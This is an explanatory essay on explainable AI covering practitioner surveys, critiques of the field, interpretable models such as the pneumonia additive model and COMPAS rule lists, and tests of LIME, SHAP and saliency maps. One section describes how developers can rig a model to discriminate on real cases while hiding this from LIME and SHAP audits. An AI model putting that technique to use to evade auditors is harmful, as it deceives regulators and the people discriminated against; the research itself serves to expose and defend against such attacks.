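The researchers became interested in practical results through a workshop on applications of XAI that several of them organised in 2023. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls that they were surprised by how few papers about applications they received. One of their favourites used XAI to improve the manufacture of solar cells. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners to find out whether more such work was hidden inside companies or in other academic fields.

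Only three of the 34 respondents (8.8%) named compliance with regulations as a goal of their explanations. This is weak evidence against the view that XAI serves regulators, because 24 of the respondents were academics and only six worked in industry. The survey would therefore have missed most of the people who handle compliance, and it was also unlikely to find hidden successes in companies. In addition, the function claim is about reassurance, and compliance is only one form of that. Enhancing trust was a goal for 58.8%, the same share as for understanding data.

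Moshkovitz and colleagues give two reasons for caution about their finding that 76.5% of respondents found the methods helpful. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and earlier research found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. The other answers make the second worry more serious. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular, but only 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter either had not checked whether the explanations were correct or had assumed they were because they matched expectations.

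The survey is still some evidence that the work has practical value. Debugging was a common goal, and a developer who fixes a bug has benefited whether or not they feel reassured. But the survey recorded only whether people felt helped, so its results don't show which of them had fixed a bug.

### What critics and defenders make of the disorder

Other critics see much the same problems as the CNIL but explain them differently. In *XAI is in trouble*, Weber, Johs and colleagues (2024) identify four: disagreement about what XAI covers, a lack of precise definitions that others adopt, questionable motivations, and limited and inconsistent evaluations. They suspect a lack of scientific rigour and the pitfalls of interdisciplinary work. One such pitfall would be a computer scientist borrowing the idea of trust from psychology but not psychologists' ways of measuring it.

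Srinivas, more gently, calls some of the problems "growing pains of a nascent field". The field's name is new enough to fit that explanation, but researchers on expert systems already knew in the 1980s that the research problem was badly defined. The CNIL researchers think outside demands keep the field unsettled. If they are right, branches that regulators and customers ignore should reach agreement sooner, whereas if the cause is poor rigour, those branches should be just as disordered.

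Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 authors, go further and call for research to move beyond XAI. They think attempts to reform it may make the confusion worse. Their criticism is narrower than their title suggests and covers only post hoc explanations of complex models that are meant to help end users decide how far to trust those models. They exempt interpretable models and accept that post hoc tools can help developers debug.

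One of their main arguments is that XAI can't give explanations that are both accurate and useful. Users won't be able to follow an explanation that captures what a large neural network does, and one simple enough for them will leave out or misrepresent part of it.

The argument works against any method meant to give a simple account of an entire complex model, but it is weaker against explanations that answer a smaller question. For example, "With £4,000 less debt you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of a model with a billion internal numbers, and an applicant can understand it. Part of the conclusion also follows from how Afroogh and colleagues define XAI. Under their definition, a model that a second model can explain with complete faithfulness was not a black box and didn't need XAI, so XAI can never completely succeed.

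In place of explanations for users, they propose that communities of experts verify and certify what AI systems produce. They compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. They would drop the XAI label and the promise of explanations for users, but keep the technical study of models, which is much of the current research, under the name "model-centered interpretability".

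The most direct defence of the field came earlier, in February 2024. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, agree that XAI has an identity crisis, but they blame it partly on five fallacies that people wrongly impute to the whole field. These are that:

- every model is either interpretable or a black box
- there is a single best explanation method
- there is one true explanation, which methods should approximate
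- a user study is the ultimate test of a method
- explanations exist to increase users' trust

They think the confusion arises because two cultures share one name. "BLUE XAI" is for the people a model affects, such as bank customers and patients, and is concerned with trust, law and ethics. "RED XAI" is for developers and researchers, who want to explore a model and find its faults. A method for developers can be complicated, so a study showing that the public doesn't understand it wouldn't be evidence against it.

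This is a good reply to anyone who treats the small number of user studies as proof that the whole field is empty, but it is less effective against more careful critics. Afroogh and colleagues criticize only explanations for end users, and Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on model internals whose main aim is scientific understanding. Researchers can still run user studies with developers to test whether a method helps them find faults.

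The defence also partly supports the function claim. Biecek and Samek found that BLUE XAI dominated the previous year's highly cited reviews. This fits the CNIL's view that reviews are written largely for outsiders. It also means that people who know XAI mainly through reviews will see more of its promises about trust than of its work on finding faults.

Biecek and Samek propose judging a method by whether it measurably benefits the people it is for. The DARPA programme's tool for finding poisoned classifiers meets this standard. The closest thing to a count of how much of the wider field meets it comes from Moshkovitz and colleagues. They found that 76% of conference papers claimed a concrete practical effect, but they did not check whether those claims were true.

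## Pneumonia and recidivism: models that need no separate explanation

Critics who want to abandon or rebuild XAI mostly do not object to interpretable models, which need no separate explanation. The remaining doubt is whether these models can predict well enough. The best-known evidence that they can comes from a hospital study of pneumonia and a court score for recidivism.

### The asthma rule

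In the mid-1990s a large research project tested machine learning models that estimated pneumonia patients' probability of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports the models' accuracy as AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset, neural networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. On another, the networks led by only about 0.02.

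The project also tried a method that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. Asthmatics probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier. The care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients.

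So the rule was true of the records, but using it to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk would have withdrawn the care that made their risk low. The test score could not reveal the problem, because the patients held back for testing had received the same care as the patients in the training data.

The researchers were sure the neural network had learned the pattern too. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthmatics. But they worried about other errors they couldn't detect. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and the network might then have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could find the weight on asthma and change it.

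### A model made of graphs

By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a method that kept this advantage without the loss of accuracy. It extends the generalized additive model, which statisticians invented in the 1980s. For the pneumonia data it has this form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a function of a single feature, such as age. It can take any shape and can be drawn as a graph. Each fᵢⱼ is a function of two features and can be drawn as a heat map. No term combines three or more features, which keeps the model readable but limits the patterns it can capture. In logistic regression, every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no pairs. The algorithm fits the single-feature functions first, then ranks the pairs by how much of the remaining error they account for. The pneumonia data had 46 features, so there were 1,035 possible pairs, and the final model used ten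 of them.

The model predicts risk by adding up one number from each graph. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death, roughly the average. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, enough to raise a 10% risk to about 23%.

The researchers tested the model on 4,352 pneumonia patients whose records they had not used in training. They also tried it on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUC figures were:

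| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The differences on pneumonia are small. The table has no neural network, but Caruana reports that the new model is as accurate as the best ones from the 1990s.

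The new model had also learned the asthma pattern, and its asthma graph showed this plainly. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, probably for similar reasons. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s. Finding them is stronger evidence for the method than the asthma graph, because the researchers didn't already know about these problems. A strange shape in the heart-rate graph also led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had recorded every normal rate as zero.

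An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data does not solve the problem. Related features, such as wheezing, would probably then absorb some of the same pattern. The expert has to use medical knowledge to choose the size of the correction, because the data don't include asthmatics whom hospitals treated like everyone else. Whether to make the repair depends on the model's purpose. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under current care should leave the pattern in.

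The graphs showed how the model made its predictions, but doctors had to explain why asthmatics survived. Caruana and colleagues caution against reading the graphs as evidence of causation. For example, the risk from age jumps at 67 and again at 86, and they could only suggest possible reasons, such as retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or chance. The model helped them find good questions about the domain, but answering those questions would take further research.

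A model's size also limits how much of it anyone can read. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers show only the few that matter most for a given patient. The numbers shown are exactly the ones the model uses, but they are only a small part of it.

### A secret score and three rules

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin notes that experts designed it without machine learning and that it needs more than 130 inputs. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it, so COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, not because it is too complex.

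Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a transparent model could do as well. They used records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had published with its own investigation of COMPAS. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this list for predicting arrest within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
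2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rule lists from CORELS predicted correctly for 66.5% of the people in the test data, and COMPAS for 66.0%. The result shows that COMPAS's secrecy does not make it more accurate, but it is not evidence that three rules predict crime well, since both methods are wrong about a third of the time.

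CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so the algorithm builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the best value that any completion of an unfinished list could reach. If that value is worse than the best list's so far, it discards the unfinished list and all its extensions. When no unfinished lists remain, it has proved that no other list built from the same candidate rules does better on the training data. Older methods add whichever rule looks best at each step and provide no way to tell how far the result is from the optimum. If the best list CORELS finds predicts badly, researchers know that short lists are inadequate, because the search did not miss a better one.

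A short rule list also gives clerks fewer entries to get wrong. If they make mistakes in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Rudin also points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider this separately, but some may not know that the score leaves it out. With the rule list, they could see the omission.

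A readable model can still be unjust. The first rule predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man in the data, even if he has no prior offences. A defence lawyer can at least see the rule and object to it.

Reading a model can also be harder than it looks. *No silver bullet*, a 2023 article, argues that even interpretable models need computed explanations, because the reasons people read off them may include irrelevant conditions. For example, the list predicts arrest for a 40-year-old woman with five prior offences. Someone working down the list would say this is because she is not a man aged 18 to 20, is not 21 to 23 with two or three offences, and has more than three offences. Only the last condition matters, since the list predicts arrest for anyone with more than three. Irrelevant conditions are much harder to spot among fifty rules than among three, but a computer can find the shortest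 sufficient reason quickly.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses cases like COMPAS to argue generally that high-stakes decisions should not rest on black boxes. Companies have a financial reason to sell them, she says, because a company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers learned that three rules work equally well. Developers also find it easier to train an opaque model and provide a partial view of it afterwards, as the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez observes in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, an account of a 2022 conference session.

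Companies can defend an opaque model by saying that a readable one would be less accurate. Rudin replies that people assume this trade-off without evidence. Her main example is a chart from DARPA's call for XAI proposals, which shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. The axes have no units, and the chart isn't based on data. In her own work on failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. In 2018 FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black-box model to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that the readable and black-box models performed equally well on FICO's data.

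Finally, Rudin argues that explaining a black box afterwards is no substitute for using an interpretable model. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and a user can't tell which. Even an explanation whose predictions closely match the model's can mislead. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses race can closely imitate one that doesn't. ProPublica's model therefore can't establish whether COMPAS uses race, though Rudin's objection doesn't show that COMPAS is fair.

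Rudin suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even the weaker rule would produce evidence that is now missing, because outsiders usually can't make the comparison.

The claim about post hoc explanations is too broad, because it applies to explanations that imitate a whole model but not to counterfactual explanations, which can be exactly true. Rudin answers that the smallest change needed to alter a decision differs between people and may depend on facts outside the database. That makes some counterfactuals less useful, but not false.

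The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about accuracy, because there is a case for using a black box if it predicts better. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the view of Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology leads to the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. The pneumonia study is a partial answer, because the most accurate model there could have led to worse outcomes. But that answer applies only where a better test score does not mean better results in practice.

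### Why an accurate simple model might exist

It may seem a lucky coincidence that three rules can match a score with 130 inputs. Rudin offers a technical reason to expect it, based on what she calls the Rashomon set. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε }

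Because finite data leave some uncertainty about which model is right, many models that predict differently can score almost equally well. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, because random forests, neural networks and other methods often reach similar accuracy on the same data despite their very different forms.

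This makes a simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one. It also suggests that a simple model is less likely with more data and less noise, because fewer models then perform close to the best, and perhaps none of them is simple.

The same idea limits what we can learn about a domain from a model. Rudin says COMPAS doesn't seem to depend heavily on past crimes, but two of the three rules count prior offences. If two models use different information and predict equally well, their accuracy is no reason to treat either as the explanation of why people reoffend.

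### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Advocates of interpretable models disagree about whether developers have to choose between accuracy and intelligibility. Caruana, who argued for interpretability in a 2017 debate with the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, wrote in the abstract of *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models* that they often do.

Studies of tabular (spreadsheet-style) data give both sides some support. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. But the gap between a readable model and a more complex one can vary widely from one dataset to another. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum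 of 1. Logistic regression scored 0.70 and boosted trees 0.72 on one dataset, but 0.36 and 0.97 on another. A single decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.93 on that second dataset, so most of the gap came from the choice of readable model.

The broadest recent comparison is TabArena, a public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TabArena*. It covers 51 datasets and includes the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), today's version of Caruana's additive model. Methods receive Elo ratings, as chess players do, based on how often each beats the others. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win about ten times for every loss. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reprint the standings from autumn 2026. The last column below shows how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset is, on average:

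| Method | Elo | Error the best method would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 17% |
| EBM (readable) | 1,254 | 21% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 23% |
| Linear model (readable) | 988 | 34% |

On these ratings, EBM should beat CatBoost on about 30% of datasets and Kumo-Tabular on fewer than 2%. Rudin's claim that algorithms differ little on such data still looks reasonable for EBM and boosted trees, which have similar errors. It looks weaker for the new foundation models. Developers train these on a huge variety of tables, and the models then make predictions for a new table from its labelled examples without further training. They did not exist in this form when Rudin wrote, and choosing a readable model now means giving up more accuracy than it did then.

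The leaderboard probably overstates how much accuracy a hospital or a court would lose by using an interpretable model. Erickson and colleagues chose datasets in which a random split into training and test cases is appropriate, so the test cases share any peculiarity of the training cases. In the pneumonia data, learning the asthma pattern would raise a model's score, and removing it would probably lower the score slightly. The leaderboard also uses fixed datasets, so it doesn't measure what Rudin gained in New York by correcting the data.

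Readable models have other drawbacks. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, without comparing them to black boxes. EBM and a method that searches for short equations were usually best at predicting a number. No method was reliably best at choosing between two categories, and a dataset's characteristics didn't help predict which method would do best on it. The methods that put the most emphasis on keeping a model small also took much longer to train. A hospital may therefore have to try several methods before it knows whether a readable model is good enough.

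### Images and language

Most of this evidence concerns data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. A short rule about pixels would be useless because a single pixel means almost nothing. Doshi-Velez gives images and audio as cases where more complex models can be more accurate, because the relations in the data are hard to summarise.

Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images but thinks it is still possible. She and her colleagues built a neural network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. The network adds up the similarities to decide on a species, so the comparisons it displays are the ones it used. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks the team derived it from. However, the network also learns how to measure similarity,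 so a person can see that it matched two heads but not which qualities made them similar.

Large language models are a harder case. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of these models, and that post hoc methods are often the only tools for understanding them. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes can't follow Rudin's advice to switch to an interpretable equivalent. It can either stop using the model, or test the summaries and study the model with methods that may give wrong explanations.

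## Testing the main explanation methods: LIME, SHAP and saliency maps

A hospital that studies its model with post hoc methods needs to know what those methods can get wrong. The best known are LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, which are all forms of feature attribution. Their numbers mean different things, and many errors come from reading one method's numbers as if they were another's.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near that prediction. Suppose a classifier decides that a message from an online discussion group is about atheism and not Christianity. LIME then works as follows:

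1. Treat the message as a list of words, each present or absent, even if the classifier itself uses something more complicated.
2. Make several thousand altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Select a few words, for example ten, and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the presence of those words.

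The linear model g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

where z runs over the altered copies, f(z) is the classifier's output and π(z) is the copy's weight. The explanation consists of the weights that g gives to the selected words. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of the picture instead of deleting words.

The classifier in this example classified 94% of the held-back messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. Of the training messages that contained "Posting", 99% were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, it classified only 57.3% correctly. A version trained on cleaned-up text did worse on the held-back messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). People recruited online, who were not machine-learning experts, could usually tell from the explanations which version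 would do better.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. There was no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. Even so, in these cases an explanation exposed a fault that the test score had not.

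Ribeiro and colleagues also described LIME's limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the colour covers the whole image. If a model's behaviour is complicated even for inputs close to the one being explained, no linear model will fit it well. They suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from its features. They proposed calculating the contributions with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. For feature i it is

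φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have this person's values and the others vary as they do in a comparison group. The fraction weights each set so that the result is an average over every order in which the features could be revealed.

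Suppose a bank's model uses only two features and gives these scores:

| | Old account | New account |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 80 | 70 |
| High debt | 60 | 30 |

An applicant with high debt and a new account scores 30. If the comparison group is spread evenly over the four cells, the average score is 60, so SHAP divides the difference of −30 between the two features.

- If her debt is revealed first, the expected score falls from 60 to 45, the average of 60 and 30. Revealing the new account then lowers it to 30. Each feature contributes −15.
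- If her account is revealed first, the expected score falls from 60 to 50, the average of 70 and 30. Revealing the debt then lowers it to 30. The account contributes −10 and the debt −20.

Averaging the two orders gives −17.5 for the debt and −12.5 for the account, which add up to −30.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this rule has all three properties they considered desirable. First, the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Second, a missing feature gets a contribution of zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, that feature's contribution does not shrink.

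Even with these properties, SHAP doesn't show how much an applicant's score would rise if she paid off her debt, which is probably what she would ask. Her score would rise by 40 points, from 30 to 70, but SHAP gives the debt a contribution of −17.5. The contribution also depends on the comparison group. If that group includes only people with low debt and old accounts, SHAP gives the debt −30 and the account −20 for the same model.

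With 20 features there are more than a million sets to consider, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample. It also commonly treats the features as independent, so it may run the model on data for people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old who has had an account for 25 years.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which pixels of an image a classifier is most sensitive to. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated it from the gradient, which measures how fast the score for a class, such as "dog", changes when a pixel changes very slightly. The brightness of the map at each pixel is

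M = max over colours of | ∂(class score) / ∂(pixel value) |

The same procedure that trains a neural network can calculate all these gradients in a single pass, so a map takes very little time to make.

Saliency maps contain some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues combined them with a method for separating regions by colour to locate objects in pictures for a public competition. Their network had learned only which objects were in a picture, not where they were. The combined method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

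Because gradients often look noisy, other researchers developed variants. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the actual image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals while working back through the network, which gives sharper pictures. GradCAM uses the network's last layer of image features and gives a coarser map.

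### Maps that ignore the model

The best-known tests of these methods date from 2018 to 2022. That is old by the standards of AI, but the tests still matter because people still use the methods.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. Separately, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network to memorise them. It gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures but could only guess on new ones. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't explain how pictures relate to their labels.

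The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, and a version of GradCAM that incorporates it, gave nearly the same map however many layers the researchers had randomised. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised much of the network. But the pattern of positive and negative values was almost unrelated to the original once the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input image remains visible in the map. An analyst judging by eye could have mistaken a useless network's map for a real explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as fully passing.

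Critics of the test replied that its result depends on the pictures. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued for a redesigned test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes such a redesign, which used images combining several objects or parts of objects, and reports that Guided Backpropagation passed it. So the method's maps depend at least partly on the model. But someone debugging a classifier of ordinary photographs would still risk getting a map that looks convincing but doesn't reflect how the classifier works. The same problem has since recurred in research on the internal workings of language models.

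### A biased model that looks innocent

LIME and SHAP both explain a model by running it on altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built models that discriminated on real cases but not on inputs the models classified as altered.

The researchers tested this on data about criminal defendants (from the COMPAS investigation), violent crime in American communities, and German loan applicants. The original models used only race or, for the loans, only sex, so an accurate explanation would always have ranked that feature first. The table shows how often the disguise removed it from first place when the disguise relied on a single harmless feature.

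| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% |

The disguise worked less well against SHAP than these figures suggest. On real cases held back for testing, the models built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as the originals, but those built to fool SHAP matched the originals in only 75% to 91% of cases. A developer would have had to give up some of the discrimination to hide the rest from SHAP.

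This experiment shows that a regulator can't clear a model of discrimination with LIME and SHAP alone, at least if the model's developer has a reason to hide something. It tested deliberate deception, so it doesn't show that either method misleads people about models that nobody has rigged. *SHLIME* (2025) is a recent attempt to make the methods resist such attacks.

An easier option for a regulator is to compare a model's decisions for each group. This would have exposed the rigged models at once, because they still discriminated on real cases. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue more generally in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that anyone who wants to know whether a model is fair should measure its fairness rather than try to infer it from an explanation.

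### What the impossibility theorem covers

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a result that holds even when the developer is honest. People often summarise it as "SHAP is no better than guessing", which is too broad.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a comparison group. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients.

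It covers how the model's output would change if one feature moved within a certain range around its present value. This question comes up in two practical tasks. One is what researchers call recourse, where an applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve her score. The other is the search for spurious features, where a developer wants to know whether something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray, affects the output at all.

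The first assumption is that the feature varies continuously around its present value and the comparison group includes some cases outside the range in question. The second is that the model comes from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and the methods give the right answer for linear models.

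Under these assumptions, suppose the user has two hypotheses about the model, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls", and chooses between them by any rule based only on the attribution. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed chance of being right when one hypothesis is true, and specificity is its guaranteed chance when the other is true. A coin toss, which has a 50% chance in both cases, already reaches this limit.

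The reason is easiest to see in a model that uses only one feature, such as the age of an account. SHAP gives that feature the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose both are 60, so the SHAP value is zero. Near the applicant's account age, the score could be rising steeply, falling steeply or flat, and in each case the scores for much older and much newer accounts could bring the average to exactly 60. Because the SHAP value depends on scores at both nearby and distant account ages, the applicant can't use it to tell which of these models the bank is using.

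The theorem guarantees only that any such rule will fail on some models, and these rules might work better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved features by up to 10% of their range, and compared what the attributions implied with what the networks did. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradient methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

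The researchers also cite a study of cancer trials that made the inference they warn against. It concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it covers features that take many values, and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. But the inference is still unsafe. A Shapley value is an average, so it can be zero for a criterion that helps when combined with some criteria and harms when combined with others.

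They recommend testing the model directly instead, by changing the feature and running the model again. In one of their examples, a developer checks whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect more than 90% of the time without any false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than a known rate. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for checking a specific suspicion but not for an open-ended search.

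*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) took the result further, proving that attributions to single features can't represent some very simple functions when the features are correlated. It also proved that attributions to groups of features can represent them, and proposed a network that learns such groups.

### The reply that explanations are statistics

Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations are summaries, as averages are. SHAP reduces a complicated function to a short list of numbers, much as an average reduces a large dataset to one number. An average income hides the gap between rich and poor, but nobody calls it false for that reason. On this view, explainable machine learning is applied statistics that summarizes learned functions instead of datasets.

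Researchers would then ask which questions they can answer with a number, rather than whether it is really an explanation. Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it captures an intuitive idea and the connection between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations meet this standard, but most feature attributions don't. Attributions are supposed to capture how important a feature is, but different methods give very different results for the same prediction, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. By contrast, when mathematicians tried to define what a machine can compute, several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent, which was a good reason to think that they had captured the idea.

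Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, similarly call it a misconception that XAI methods can be wrong. An explanation has to be simpler than the model, so it always leaves something out, and somebody can always hide something there. They think fooling every method at once is much harder. Slack and colleagues' results give this some support, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

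This is a good answer to the charge that LIME and SHAP are misleading, but accepting it means giving up most of what their inventors promised. Ribeiro and colleagues offered LIME as a way to decide whether to trust a model, but Bordt and colleagues doubt that any single statistic can capture something as broad as trust, and they expect explanations to be useful mainly to experts. Scientists regularly misread p-values, which are simpler than SHAP values and have a precise meaning, so a bank customer has little chance of reading a SHAP value correctly without help.

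Freiesleben and König worry that explainable AI could become a "trust-washing machine", and they complain that researchers publish methods without saying what they are for. The purpose can change which explanation is right. A counterfactual that tells a rejected loan applicant how to get approved should leave out her age, because she can't change it. But if she wants to contest the rejection, the counterfactual should include her age, because age discrimination may be her best argument.

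### A defence with conditions

Oh defends post hoc methods as tools for scientific research. Scientists often make progress using simplifications they know to be false in detail, and an approximate account of a model can be useful in the same way if researchers know its limits and test what it suggests. Perfect accuracy is also unrealistic, since Oh cites proofs that finding explanations that are both readable and exactly faithful is computationally intractable for most models that are at all complex.

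This argument depends heavily on Oh's assumptions that the method suits the task, that someone has validated it, and that the model is open to inspection. Oh also treats the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a reason to prefer methods built for a specific task. A biologist who gets a false lead from SHAP can discover the mistake in the laboratory, but a patient or a loan applicant usually has no such check, so the defence doesn't extend to them.

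In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose two requirements for validating explanation methods when nobody knows the correct explanation. First, a method should give consistent results when someone applies it in slightly different but related ways. Second, the methods that meet this standard should agree with each other. Consistency comes first because unreliable methods could agree by accident.

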